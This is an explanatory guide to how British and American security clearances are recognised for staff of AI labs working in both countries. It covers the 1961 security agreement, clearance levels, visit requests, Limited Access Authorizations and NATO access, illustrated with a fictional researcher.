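# Recognition of UK and US security clearances for AI company staff who work in both countries

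## What is a security clearance, and what does it mean for another country to recognise it?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is material that a government has formally marked for protection because its disclosure could harm national security. The United Kingdom and the United States run separate clearance systems, with different levels, checks and rules on nationality. Under a General Security Agreement that dates from 1961, one government confirms that a named person holds a clearance, and the other relies on that confirmation for a particular visit or contract. The second government does not convert the person's clearance into one of its own.

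The question arises for AI companies because several of the largest have headquarters in America and research offices in London. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reported that Anthropic had taken office space there for 800 people, roughly four times its London headcount. OpenAI employed around 200 people in the city when it announced its first permanent office there, which will have room for 544, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said London staff would "own key components" of the company's frontier research, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The same article put Google DeepMind's UK workforce at around 2,000.

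These companies also hire people of many nationalities, and governments can restrict access to AI models by nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The order was an export control and was unrelated to security clearances. A clearance concerns only government secrets, and a lab's model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run the model, are not classified unless a government classifies them. The company and export law determine who may handle the weights.

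### From sponsor to access

Catrin Hale, a fictional researcher, is a British citizen who tests models in the London office of an American lab. The Ministry of Defence awards the lab's British subsidiary a contract that involves SECRET material, and Catrin will do the work.

Catrin cannot apply for a clearance herself. She needs a sponsor, the government body or approved contractor that requests a clearance for a specific role. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the main provider of UK clearances, describes the process in its guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The sponsor, usually through a human resources officer or company security controller, confirms that the role requires a clearance and that the employer has already carried out a pre-employment check called the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The sponsor then opens an application, and Catrin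 fills in a security questionnaire. UKSV checks her answers against crime and security databases and, depending on the level, with credit agencies, supervisors and referees. At the higher levels it also interviews the applicant, usually for about three hours, about subjects including money, family, drugs, foreign travel and general political views. UKSV, the department concerned or a security unit that serves several departments then decides whether to grant the clearance. Someone already working under contract can appeal against a refusal, first inside the organisation that made it and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel.

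An employee of an American contractor goes through much the same steps. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most US clearances. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, an employee can begin the process only after the company has worked out which jobs require classified access under its contracts. The employee fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and investigators check it. Trained adjudicators then assess the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability against a standard set of guidelines, as DCSA's *Adjudications* describes. The company cannot grant or refuse a clearance. The biggest difference from the British system is that non-citizens cannot hold a US clearance. In rare cases, DCSA gives a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which covers specified information for a single programme.

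A person needs more than a favourable decision to see classified information. Under the American rulebook for contractors, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), an "authorized person" must have a favourable decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know means that whoever holds the information has judged that the recipient requires it to carry out a classified contract or programme. British practice applies the same principle. If Catrin's clearance covers SECRET and her contract is for testing language models, she is not entitled to see SECRET files about submarines.

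A company site also needs government approval, called a facility security clearance, to hold classified material. British officials long called such sites "List X", and the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) still treats the two terms as synonyms. The Ministry of Defence helps companies get this approval when a contract requires them to hold material at SECRET or above. Catrin's office does not need it if she will read the documents only on the ministry's premises. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) describes a separate scheme for accrediting companies that must supply vetted staff to government contracts. An accredited company gets an account through which it can sponsor its own staff.

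eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company seeking a facility clearance to exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and appoint a US citizen as its security officer. An American lab's facility clearance therefore cannot cover its London office, and the lab needs British approval to hold SECRET documents there. A company also cannot apply for a US clearance on its own behalf, so a government contracting body or an already cleared contractor must put it forward. Permission to store classified material is a separate decision.

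### Why a clearance is not a personal licence

Catrin's clearance belongs to her sponsor, not to her, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV) tells applicants this. If she leaves, the sponsor has to inform UKSV. A new employer with a cleared role for her can then ask UKSV to transfer the clearance, and UKSV decides whether it qualifies. UKSV's guidance for existing holders, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, allows transfers at the same level or a lower one.

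The American rule is nearly the same. A contractor's clearance generally lasts as long as the person works continuously for the cleared company and can reasonably expect to need classified access. DCSA asks company security officers to keep reviewing the number of cleared staff and to reduce it where they can.

The practical reason is that vetting describes someone at the time of the checks, and debts, arrests and new relationships can come later. Both governments have ways to monitor people after clearing them, but the British government relies heavily on the employer to notice and report problems. Catrin must also report a new partner, a change of nationality or a serious change in her finances. Once she has no sponsor, nobody is responsible for managing the clearance, and the original decision becomes steadily less informative.

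In both the UK and the US, a lab cannot get a pool of researchers cleared in case classified work turns up. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), officials do not accept speculative requests, or requests for a higher level than the contract requires. They may make an exception during bidding if the foreign government or international organisation behind the contract confirms in writing that bidders need access. In the US, a company can begin the process before someone joins, once they have accepted a written job offer, provided that the job starts within 30 days of the clearance.

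### The levels in each country

The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance lists the British clearance levels and the checks for each. DCSA's *FAQs* list the American levels but still use retired names for the investigations. *Levels of Security Clearance*, a guide from the jobs site ClearedJobs, gives the current names, Tier 3 and Tier 5. The last column below shows approximate matches, not official equivalents.

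| Level | What it opens | Main checks | Nearest level in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: BPSS (not a clearance) | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None |
| UK: Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | Posts near public figures at risk, or with access to sites or information of value to terrorists | BPSS, questionnaire, full criminal record, Security Service records | None |
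| UK: Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history | Secret |
| UK: Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees | Top Secret |
| US: Confidential | Information up to Confidential | Tier 3 investigation | SC |
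| US: Secret | Information up to Secret | Tier 3 investigation | SC |
| US: Top Secret | Information up to Top Secret | Tier 5 investigation | DV |
| US: access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) | Intelligence that could expose sources, methods or analysis | Tier 5 investigation and a separate approval | DV, for codeword material |

The two countries have different numbers of clearance levels because they classify information differently. Britain has no CONFIDENTIAL level. When an ally sends CONFIDENTIAL material, British officials generally protect it as though it were SECRET, so a British reader needs SC for material that an American can read with the lowest US clearance. The UK government warns its staff not to demand a SECRET-level clearance from an ally's officials before letting them see that ally's own CONFIDENTIAL papers.

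BPSS and CTC, the lowest British vetting levels, check things that the American levels do not. BPSS confirms an employee's identity and right to work in the UK, while CTC is mainly about terrorism. Neither permits access to another country's classified information at CONFIDENTIAL or above, so a London researcher who has "passed vetting" only at these levels has no clearance that Britain could usefully confirm to the US government.

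SCI makes the highest US and UK clearances harder to compare. It is a category of intelligence with its own access controls, and DCSA lists eligibility for it separately from Secret and Top Secret. An American with a Top Secret clearance may have no SCI access. Britain has no separate level called SCI. It requires DV for TOP SECRET codeword material, and a DV holder still needs a reason to see any particular item.

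The two countries also review clearances on different schedules. British policy calls for a formal review of SC after 10 years, or 7 if the person works for a contractor without a facility security clearance, and of DV after 7 years. US clearances do not expire, but the Defense Department runs continuous automated record checks on cleared people and has them update their questionnaire every five years. Two clearances that look alike in the table can therefore rest on evidence of different ages.

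### Three meanings of recognition

When people ask whether America "recognises" a British clearance, they may be asking whether it accepts Britain's assurance, reuses Britain's investigation, or converts the British clearance into an American one. These three arrangements would leave Catrin in very different positions.

Suppose Catrin now holds SC and must spend three days at a cleared site in Virginia, discussing SECRET results from a joint project. Her company's security officer completes a request for visit, the form that governments exchange for this purpose. A British authority processes it and sends it to the American authority responsible for the site, which approves or rejects the visit. The UK government advises contractors to allow 20 working days. Nobody investigates Catrin again, and her clearance remains British. For this visit, the Americans accept Britain's personnel security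 assurance, which confirms that she holds a clearance at a stated level.

An assurance can also support a longer job. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains how a citizen of a NATO country who works for a cleared American company can see NATO classified information. The person's own government confirms the clearance to DCSA, and the access covers one named NATO contract. If Catrin moved to the lab's Californian headquarters and joined such a contract, she could use her British clearance to see NATO classified information for it, but not US classified information.

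Reusing an investigation would go further. The receiving government would base its own decision on the other's background checks. American agencies already do this for each other, and under federal policy they should start a new investigation only when a new clearance requires one. The UK and US do this much less with each other. Suppose Catrin, now in California, needs US Secret information for one programme and her employer seeks an LAA. The application can include her British clearance certificate, if she has one, as a supporting document, but this does not appear to spare her any step. DCSA still requires a Tier 5 investigation, the level it uses for Top Secret, even though an LAA stops at Secret. She may also have to complete extra forms because she has lived abroad within the past ten years.

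Catrin cannot exchange her SC for an American Secret clearance and use it on any contract where an American colleague could, though many people probably imagine recognition works this way. Under US policy, non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, and DCSA states explicitly that an LAA is not a clearance. An American colleague who moved to London would have no obvious way to exchange a clearance either, because the British list of checks for SC and DV makes no provision for substituting a foreign one.

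The reason is that allied governments share the work of vetting. The UK government explains that, under international security obligations, a person's country of nationality usually does the vetting, and the host country only occasionally considers doing it. Other governments can then rely on that country's assurance, so they have little reason to issue a second clearance. This works for an engineer on a short visit to an ally's shipyard, but less well for Catrin if she settles in California for five years, because she may need access to American secrets there and it was the UK government that vetted her.

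## What have the UK and US agreed, and how does one confirm a clearance to the other?

The British and American governments signed the General Security Agreement on 14 April 1961. Under it, each relies on the other's clearances. Neither government appears to have published the text, but later agreements that apply it and each government's instructions to contractors show much of how it works. The two governments' security authorities confirm clearances to each other, and companies and their employees cannot do this themselves.

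Besides a confirmed clearance, the employee needs the government that produced the information to agree to release it to the other country. That government can refuse even when it has no doubts about the employee.

### The agreements of 1948 and 1950

In August 1948 the American and British Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the two countries' armed forces, approved a security agreement. The text appears with six related papers in the US Department of State's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*. Each side promised to keep the other's classification markings and to guard the information accordingly. Each also promised not to use the information to produce anything except for military purposes, and not to disclose it to a third nation without the other's consent. The agreement contained no procedure for checking individuals, so in effect each country decided which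 of its own people to trust and relied on the other to do the same.

Officials added to these rules at meetings in Washington in January 1950. The resulting papers became known as the Burns–Templer Agreements, after Major General James Burns, who led the American delegation, and Lieutenant General Sir Gerald Templer, who led the British one. The two sides adopted a policy of "full and frank interchange" of military information and intelligence, except in a limited number of fields. Either government could add a newly developed field to the exceptions by notifying the other.

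Much of the negotiation concerned third countries. The 1948 agreement treated Britain, the Dominions and India as separate nations, so Britain needed American consent before it could pass American information to Australia. The 1950 papers relaxed this for projects that both governments had approved in advance. The two countries had already set up a joint board to consider releasing jointly developed information to other nations. The board's decisions had to be unanimous, so each government had a veto. An American document did not become joint property just because the Americans had given Britain a copy.

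Under one of the 1950 papers, either country could employ citizens of third countries on classified military work at its own discretion, provided it applied adequate safeguards. Later UK–US documents are stricter about this, which matters to AI labs because they recruit worldwide.

### The unpublished agreement of 1961

The British government publicly acknowledged the General Security Agreement in 1987, when Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, included it in a list of major UK–US defence arrangements that he gave Parliament (Hansard, the official parliamentary record, 1987). In 2000 an MP, Robert Key, asked the government to place a copy in the House of Commons Library. John Spellar, a minister, replied that the agreement was still classified and that both governments would have to agree to declassify it. British officials were discussing this with the Americans at the time (Hansard, 2000),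 but neither government seems to have published the text since.

The "U.S.-UK General Security Agreement" was clearly still in use in March 2020, when the UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) instructed departments to oversee security at government sites under it. The UK government's list of General Security Agreements in force that month includes Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Japan, Poland and Spain, but not the United States. Every entry on the list links to a published treaty, so officials probably left out the American agreement because they had no public text to link to.

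The two governments have amended the 1961 agreement and added more detailed arrangements under it, including an Industrial Security Annex dated 18 April 1984. The UK government's *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005), a UK–US agreement signed in July 2002, applies the 1961 agreement and the annex. The US Department of State's *Defense Cooperation* (2009), a memorandum on equipment for soldiers, cites a Security Implementing Arrangement of 27 January 2003 and does not list the annex among the documents it is based on. The 2003 arrangement has probably replaced the annex, because the United States and the Netherlands made the same kind of replacement in their own arrangements.

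A lab's lawyers therefore cannot read the main agreement their employees' visits would depend on, though they can read several agreements that put it into practice. The UK government also published the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty of 2007, which recognises the principles of the 1961 agreement but mainly concerns exports. Separate agreements cover intelligence and nuclear information.

### What the public UK–US documents require

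The US Department of State's *Research and Development Projects* (2000) gives the fullest public account of the security terms. It is a memorandum between the US Department of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence on joint research, from basic science up to the stage before full development. It took effect on 26 April 2000 for 25 years, so its original term ended in April 2025, although the two governments could extend it. Its security obligations continue even if the memorandum has expired.

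Under these terms, the country where a contractor receives a classified contract oversees security there. If a joint project placed such a contract with a lab's London subsidiary, British officials would check that the company could protect the information, clear the site and staff where necessary, and inspect the site from time to time. The Americans would rely on that work, just as the British would rely on American officials to supervise a contractor in Virginia. The government that confirms someone's clearance therefore also supervises the place where that person works.

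Under the memorandum, classified material moves only through official channels between the governments, or through other channels that both security authorities have approved. It carries markings that show its level, its country of origin and the conditions of its release. The recipient may use it only for the purposes of the memorandum. Information can be classified up to SECRET unless the two sides authorise a higher level for a particular project. Before the two sides exchange any classified information, the security authorities must approve written instructions for the project and a guide to classifying its information.

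The originating government must consent in writing before its information is released to a "Third Party", which the memorandum defines as any other government and any person whose government is not one of the two. A French researcher in a London office therefore counts as a third party, even if the British government has cleared them to SECRET. Under the 1950 papers, the British government could have decided for itself whether to employ a French citizen on classified work, but it would now need American consent before showing that employee American information from the project.

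Companies can face a similar restriction. A contractor controlled by citizens or organisations from a third country may receive the project's classified information only if enforceable measures deny those citizens or organisations access, or if the other government has approved it. This clause does not restrict a British subsidiary for having an American owner, because the United States is one of the two participants. Under the 2009 memorandum, however, a contractor incorporated outside the two countries is a third party, so a lab would have a problem if it employed its researchers through an Irish company rather than a British one.

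### What an assurance probably contains

None of these public UK–US documents defines a personnel security assurance. The closest published model is the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* between the Dutch and American defence ministries. It implements a General Security Agreement that came into force in August 1960, eight months before its UK–US equivalent. The terms below are Dutch–US terms, and the UK–US ones may differ.

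The Dutch–American arrangement provides two kinds of assurance. If a person works for a Dutch agency or contractor, Dutch officials certify the level of clearance the person already holds. If a Dutch citizen is going to work for the American government or an American contractor, Dutch officials state whether that person is eligible for a clearance at the level the Americans have specified. The second kind would suit a researcher who moves from a London office to an American headquarters, although it only reports the home government's judgement.

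When the Americans ask about a Dutch employee whose clearance is missing or too low, Dutch officials reply that they cannot give the assurance without further consultation. They may then begin the necessary checks. After giving an assurance, they must tell the Americans if they learn anything adverse about the person and what they intend to do about it. If they suspend the clearance, they must tell the Americans and explain why. The Americans can ask for a review if they give their reasons. The same rules apply when Dutch officials ask about an American employee.

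Without these duties to report problems, a government could keep relying on an assurance after the employee's own government had lost confidence in that person. The UK–US arrangement of 2003 probably includes similar duties, but the public documents do not show whether it does. The Dutch–American arrangement is also not enforceable under international law, and the two ministries resolve disagreements by discussion.

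For comparison, Britain's published treaty with France obliges each side to supply details of its security laws and policies on request, so that the two can keep their standards comparable. Britain's treaty with Luxembourg (UK government, 2016) defines a clearance as a finding, after an investigation, that someone is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. It also makes classified information that a contractor produces the property of one of the governments. If a similar rule applied to an AI lab's classified contract, the lab would not own the classified results its researchers wrote.

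The clearest public American statement about British clearances is a non-binding note that the US Department of State sent to the British embassy in August 2011. In it, the department accepted that employees with suitable British clearances may receive access to classified American defence articles in accordance with the 1961 agreement, but the note does not oblige American officials to grant that access.

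### Who asks, and who answers

In Britain, the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group acts as the National Security Authority, which has ultimate responsibility for classified information exchanged with other countries. The Ministry of Defence is the Designated Security Authority, which has the main responsibility for security in industry. In the US, DCSA deals with these matters for contractors. According to DCSA's *International Programs*, one part of the agency handles visit requests for cleared American employees going abroad, checks on foreign sites, and security assurances for American and foreign nationals.

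| What needs confirming or approving | Who starts the request | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| A British employee's clearance | An American security authority, using a personnel clearance information sheet | The Cabinet Office, or the Ministry of Defence for defence contracts |
| A British site's clearance | The American contractor's security officer, through DCSA, using a facility clearance information sheet | The Cabinet Office or the Ministry of Defence |
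| A British employee's visit to an American site | The British company's security officer, through a British security authority | The American authority responsible for the site |
| An American employee's visit to a British site | The American company's security officer, through DCSA | The British authority responsible for the site |

An American contractor that wants to give part of a classified contract to a lab's London subsidiary must find out whether the London site has a facility clearance. The contractor's security officer completes an information sheet with the site's name and address, a security contact, the clearance level required and the contract that creates the need. DCSA then asks the British authorities whether the site is cleared. The contractor must have export authorisation before it negotiates or awards the contract, and it must have the site's clearance verified again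 every year.

British officials look up the site and reply. The UK government does not issue certificates of facility clearance, so the London company cannot show the Americans one instead. If the site has no clearance, British officials can consider starting the approval process only if the foreign contracting authority asks them to. The guidance invites British companies to contact the authorities if a foreign customer insists on a facility clearance for a site where nobody will handle classified material.

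The procedure for checking a person is similar. A foreign security authority sends the personnel information sheet to the Cabinet Office or, for a defence contract, to the Ministry of Defence's Security Advice Centre. For contracts outside defence, the UK government rejects forms completed by the individual or the contractor. Britain issues personal clearance certificates only for work with NATO and the European Space Agency. DCSA's published instructions for the personnel sheet also concern NATO contracts. For an ordinary visit under a UK–US project, the visit request itself appears to confirm the clearance, because a British authority processes it before the Americans see it.

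If the employee has no clearance yet, nationality matters. British officials will consider vetting British nationals for contracts from foreign governments and international organisations. They will consider vetting other nationals only for NATO contracts, and only if the person works for a UK-based contractor and has lived in the UK continuously for the past five years. Under these rules, a German researcher in London could not get a British clearance for a classified Pentagon contract, however long they had lived there. This guidance does not cover contracts from the British government.

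In 2021 the UK government said vetting took an average of one calendar month for SC and roughly three to six months for DV, and it described these as minimum timescales. People without enough UK residence may wait longer. The UK guidance on clearances dates from December 2021 and its guidance on visits from March 2020, so a company should confirm the forms and lead times with the Cabinet Office before relying on either.

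### Visits, and what the host may refuse

Most travel between a lab's offices does not require a request for visit. The British guidance requires one when contractor staff go to non-British-government sites abroad to discuss classified information at CONFIDENTIAL or above. A researcher who flies from London to San Francisco to work on the company's own unclassified models does not need one, although export rules may still restrict which technology that researcher can see.

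When a visit involves classified information, the memorandum of 2000 requires the request to cite both the memorandum and the arrangement for the specific project, and to follow a procedure agreed in the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group. A lab cannot use a clearance to arrange a general exchange of classified research with an American agency. A government programme must first have brought the two sides together and defined what they will share.

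The UK government advises British contractors to allow 20 working days for planning purposes. Each country's security authority sets its own lead time, and the guidance does not guarantee a decision within 20 days. An approval's duration also depends on the host country's visit procedures, which visitors must follow under the memorandum. Frequent travellers can go on a list for recurring visits, which both governments handle through official channels.

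Both governments must authorise the visit, and the host's security authority can reject it. The British guidance does not describe a way to appeal. The host can also approve a visit but limit what the visitor sees, because visitors must obey the host's security rules and the need-to-know principle still applies. If the two governments disagree about how the memorandum applies, they can only consult each other, because the memorandum rules out taking disputes to national courts or international tribunals.

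### Permission to release the information

Even when a person holds a clearance, officials must decide separately whether the other country may have the information. The US government's national disclosure policy sets out which classified military information it may release to which foreign governments. Under the UK–US memorandum of 2009, the two sides could exchange information only if the exchange was consistent with the supplier's disclosure policy and export control laws. The exchange also had to avoid creating liability to the owners of any intellectual property.

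Two SECRET documents about the same system can therefore be open to different readers. American officials might share one with the UK on how a model performed in joint tests, but withhold another on weaknesses in an American military network. An American with a Secret clearance could read both, while a British employee with SC could read only the first, even if the British employee had passed more demanding checks.

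British officials apply similar tests before they release British information. The release must meet a demonstrable business requirement, the recipient must need to know the information, and the originator, the organisation that produced it, must have consented. The foreign partner must be able and willing to protect the information, and the two sides must have agreed how. A contractor usually needs approval from the government department concerned before it sends classified material abroad. Material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above must carry the prefix "UK" so that a foreign recipient can see where it came from.

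The originator still controls a document after first releasing it. If the Pentagon gives a document to the Ministry of Defence, the ministry cannot pass it to Canada just because Canada is a close ally of both countries. It also cannot pass the document to a British contractor for an unrelated purpose. The Chiefs of Staff agreed much the same rule about third nations in 1948.

### Catrin's meeting in Virginia

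Suppose Catrin Hale's Ministry of Defence contract, for which she holds SC, becomes part of a joint project with the Pentagon to test whether language models can summarise military reports accurately. The project team plans a SECRET meeting at a cleared contractor's site in Virginia, starting Monday 1 March 2027. The terms below follow the 2000 memorandum, assuming it or something similar still applies.

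Catrin's security officer should send the request for visit to the Ministry of Defence by Monday 1 February, twenty working days before the meeting. The form identifies the project, and Catrin's part in the testing explains why she needs to attend. The ministry then passes the request to the Americans. If they have not replied by 1 March, she has no authority to attend, even though her clearance is still valid.

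The first of the meeting's three agenda items is a set of joint test results, which both governments have approved for the project, so Catrin can see them. The second is an American report on errors the model made when it processed reports from a US Army unit. American officials have not approved that report for release to Britain, so Catrin leaves the room while the others discuss it. An American engineer from her company, who holds a Secret clearance and works on the same problem, stays.

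Catrin presents the third item herself, a British analysis marked UK SECRET. The Ministry of Defence had to agree to its release before the meeting, and the slides had to reach Virginia through an approved channel, so she could not email them from her work laptop. The American participants may use the analysis for the project but need British consent to share it with a Canadian or Australian partner.

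The rules still apply to Catrin when she returns to London. The memorandum treats what she learned in Virginia as if the Americans had supplied it to the British government. She may use it for the joint project, but not to improve the lab's commercial model unless the Americans agree. If she thinks someone has disclosed it by mistake, her company has to report the incident. British officials must then inform the Americans, investigate, and report back on what they have done to prevent another disclosure.

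Her colleague Luc, a French citizen, also holds SC for the Ministry of Defence contract, but Catrin cannot tell him about the SECRET test results from Virginia until the Americans consent in writing. If Luc were also a British citizen, the general British guidance would allow him access without asking the Americans first, provided that officials saw no actual or potential conflict of loyalty and the project had no stricter rule.

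## What access can a British researcher get when working for a US company in America?

A British citizen cannot hold an American security clearance, whatever clearance they hold in the UK. DCSA makes no exception for close allies. The rule comes from Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (White House, 1995), which reserves clearances for US citizens but lets agencies give limited access to non-citizens with special expertise.

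If Catrin Hale takes a job at the lab's Californian headquarters, her new employer can request a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for her. If she stays with the London subsidiary and only visits California, the Americans can rely on her British clearance.

### Visiting America or taking a job there

Once the American parent company hires Catrin, American rules on non-citizen employees apply to her, even if she has the same desk and project as when she was visiting.

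The lab cannot avoid those rules by calling her a visitor, because the contractor rulebook in eCFR forbids companies to use visit authorisations to employ foreign nationals who need export-controlled information. Under the rulebook, Catrin could still stay on the London payroll and work at the American site for an extended period if a contract or government agreement made her presence there essential. The American company would have to notify DCSA beforehand and send it a copy of the visit approval or export authorisation. This arrangement would suit a researcher who is needed in America for one joint project, but not one whom the lab wants in California permanently.

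| Catrin's position | Whose vetting counts | What she can see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the British subsidiary, visiting or on assignment | Britain's | US information that American officials have approved for the visit |
| Employee of the American company, with an LAA | America's | Specified US information up to Secret, for one programme |
| Employee of the American company, on a NATO contract | Britain's | NATO information for that contract |
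| Employee of the American company, after becoming a US citizen | America's | US information up to the level of her clearance, if she needs to know it |

### When an LAA is possible

The rulebook requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. DCSA can grant an LAA only in rare cases, where a person has unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract. The company must also show that no cleared or "clearable" US citizen is readily available. Including "clearable" citizens makes this test much harder to pass, because an American who has never held a clearance but could probably get one counts as an alternative to Catrin.

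A lab with hundreds of American researchers would struggle to show that none of them could do ordinary model testing. It would have a better case if Catrin had invented the method the contract depends on and nobody else could yet apply it reliably. Even then, a senior official at the agency that awarded the contract would have to approve the request.

The executive order also bars Catrin from seeing information at a higher level than the United States could release to Britain, and it requires that American officials be able to investigate the past ten years of her life. The head of an agency, or its senior security official, can make exceptions for substantial national security interests.

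Some information is off limits under an LAA:

- Top Secret information
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as details of how the government encrypts its messages
- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, two legal categories that cover nuclear weapons information
- anything that American officials have not approved for release to the person's country of citizenship

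These exclusions rule out much of the government work that an AI lab might want Catrin to do. She could not read intelligence reports to check a model's summaries of them, for example, or compare a model's answers with real nuclear weapon designs. An LAA would be more useful for military logistics or maintenance, where the relevant documents may be classified no higher than Secret.

The citizenship condition also affects Catrin's French colleague Luc, who holds a British SC. If he moved to California, American officials would ask what they could release to France, despite his British clearance and his years in London.

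### Applying for an LAA

Imagine that the Pentagon hires the lab to test a language model that plans supply convoys. Catrin, now in California, designed the method for finding the model's mistakes, and she needs Secret reports on past convoys to use it. DCSA's instructions set out the application as follows:

1. The lab obtains either a written decision from an authorised official that the information can be disclosed to her, or an export licence from the State Department. It needs one of these because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The LAA does not count as export permission.
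2. The lab completes DD Form 3134, the application form for an LAA. The programme executive officer, or an equivalent official responsible for the contract, endorses it.
3. The lab sends DCSA the form, proof of Catrin's citizenship, the disclosure decision or export licence, and her foreign clearance certificate, if she has one.
4. The lab gives DCSA a copy of its approved technology control plan, which sets out which staff may reach export-controlled technology and how the company enforces this. DCSA must have the plan before it grants the LAA.
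5. After DCSA approves the application, the lab's security officer has Catrin complete Standard Form 86 and requests a Tier 5 investigation.

DD Form 3134, the Department of Defense's *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), requires the employer to describe Catrin's unusual skills and give a compelling reason for not using a US citizen. The employer must also say where the classified material is and how it will control her access to secure areas and reassess her trustworthiness every year.

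Catrin may not need an LAA if her work only takes her into a building where other people handle classified material. In that case the company asks the agency that awarded the contract to approve her access to the area.

### What her British clearance contributes

DCSA asks for a foreign clearance certificate only "if available", and Catrin probably will not have one, because Britain does not issue them for Ministry of Defence contracts like hers. She may also have no active British clearance once she has left her British sponsor.

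Her British vetting could still appear on DD Form 3134, which records when someone completed a background investigation and which organisation or foreign government carried it out. The lab submits this form before DCSA begins its own investigation, so the British vetting may be the only investigation the lab can list. Listing it might reassure the officials who review the application, but she would still need the Tier 5 investigation.

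### How long it takes and how many people get one

DCSA does not appear to publish how many LAAs it grants or refuses, or how long they take. The Pentagon could probably produce at least some of these figures, because the privacy notice on DD Form 3134 says officials may use the records for statistical analysis and reporting.

The data on ordinary clearances are also poor. Since 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has required agencies to report the number and speed of their investigations every quarter. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2026 that the data on speed were not reliable enough for ODNI to oversee the system.

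A Limited Access Authorization probably takes longer than an ordinary Secret clearance, because the employer first needs a disclosure decision or export licence, and the investigation is the one Americans undergo for Top Secret. Investigators may also need records and interviews from Britain. *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, warns of substantial delays when an applicant is in Great Britain and investigators need to interview them.

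Catrin cannot start classified work while she waits for her LAA. DCSA can give US citizens temporary access for up to a year during their investigations, but the rulebook excludes non-citizens. If the convoy contract lasts only a year, her LAA could arrive too late to be useful.

### Working under an LAA

The LAA would let Catrin read the convoy reports but not a Secret document from another contract, even if a colleague thought it would help her. DCSA treats any access outside the LAA's scope as a compromise of classified information, meaning an unauthorised disclosure.

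Her working conditions would also differ from her American colleagues'. A Pentagon inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-245764* (2026), requires inspectors to check that LAA holders cannot move freely through areas where people store or discuss classified information. A cleared US citizen must keep continuous control of the material. On Defense Department computer systems, LAA holders can access only the classified or sensitive information that officials have specifically authorised for them. A lab that normally lets researchers search shared folders and join one another's projects would have to separate Catrin's work from everything else on the classified system.

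Under the rulebook, an LAA does not cover classified information from a "third-party government", but DCSA's instructions allow access if the government or organisation that supplied the information consents in writing. If the convoy project used Australian reports, the lab should get Australia's written consent and ask DCSA to confirm that this is enough. DCSA's wording covers information from any other government, so Catrin might need written British consent even to read a British document in California.

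DCSA cancels the LAA when the programme ends. If the lab then wants Catrin on another classified contract, it has to explain again why she needs access and why no American can do the work. An American colleague could move to the new contract with the same clearance.

### NATO contracts

If a British researcher's American employer wins a NATO contract, the researcher can use their British clearance on that contract without a Limited Access Authorization or a Tier 5 investigation.

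The NATO contracting authority writes a selection letter confirming that the contract requires the British researcher to have a clearance. Her employer sends this to DCSA with proof of her citizenship, a personnel clearance information sheet and her NATO clearance certificate, if she has one. DCSA then asks the British government to verify her clearance. Once it does, DCSA notifies the company's security officer, who must brief her on NATO's rules before she sees any NATO classified information. She also needs an approved visit request for each site named in the letter, and a new letter for each further contract.

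The rulebook does not limit this route to Secret information. A British researcher with DV could apparently see NATO Top Secret information for a NATO contract while still being barred from US Top Secret information. The researcher would also need an LAA if the project used US Secret documents.

The certificate must come from the person's country of citizenship. Luc would therefore need one from France, even though Britain vetted him. A colleague from a country outside NATO would need the consent of both the NATO Office of Security and the body that awarded the contract.

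### Sending her back to London

An American company cannot assign a non-citizen employee to work outside the United States on a programme that involves classified access. DCSA applies this rule even to "intending citizens", people who plan to become Americans. If the lab hired Catrin in California and obtained an LAA for her, it could not send her to its London office for six months to continue the same classified work.

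Making her a consultant would probably not help. DCSA's instructions bar companies from sending consultants abroad for work that requires classified access. The rulebook permits this under certain conditions but treats consultants as employees for security purposes, so the ban on sending non-citizens would presumably still apply.

Catrin could instead rejoin the British subsidiary, which could request a new British clearance for her if it had a suitable contract. She could then see the American information only if the United States had released it to Britain for that work. A researcher who expects to move between the two offices may find it more practical to stay on the British payroll and visit America. The lab should settle which company will employ her before she transfers, because that determines which government's vetting counts.

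### Green cards and new citizens

Permanent residence in the United States (a green card) does not make a foreigner eligible for a clearance. Green-card holders still need an LAA. DD Form 3134 has separate boxes for an "immigrant alien" and a "foreign national", but the same questions follow for both.

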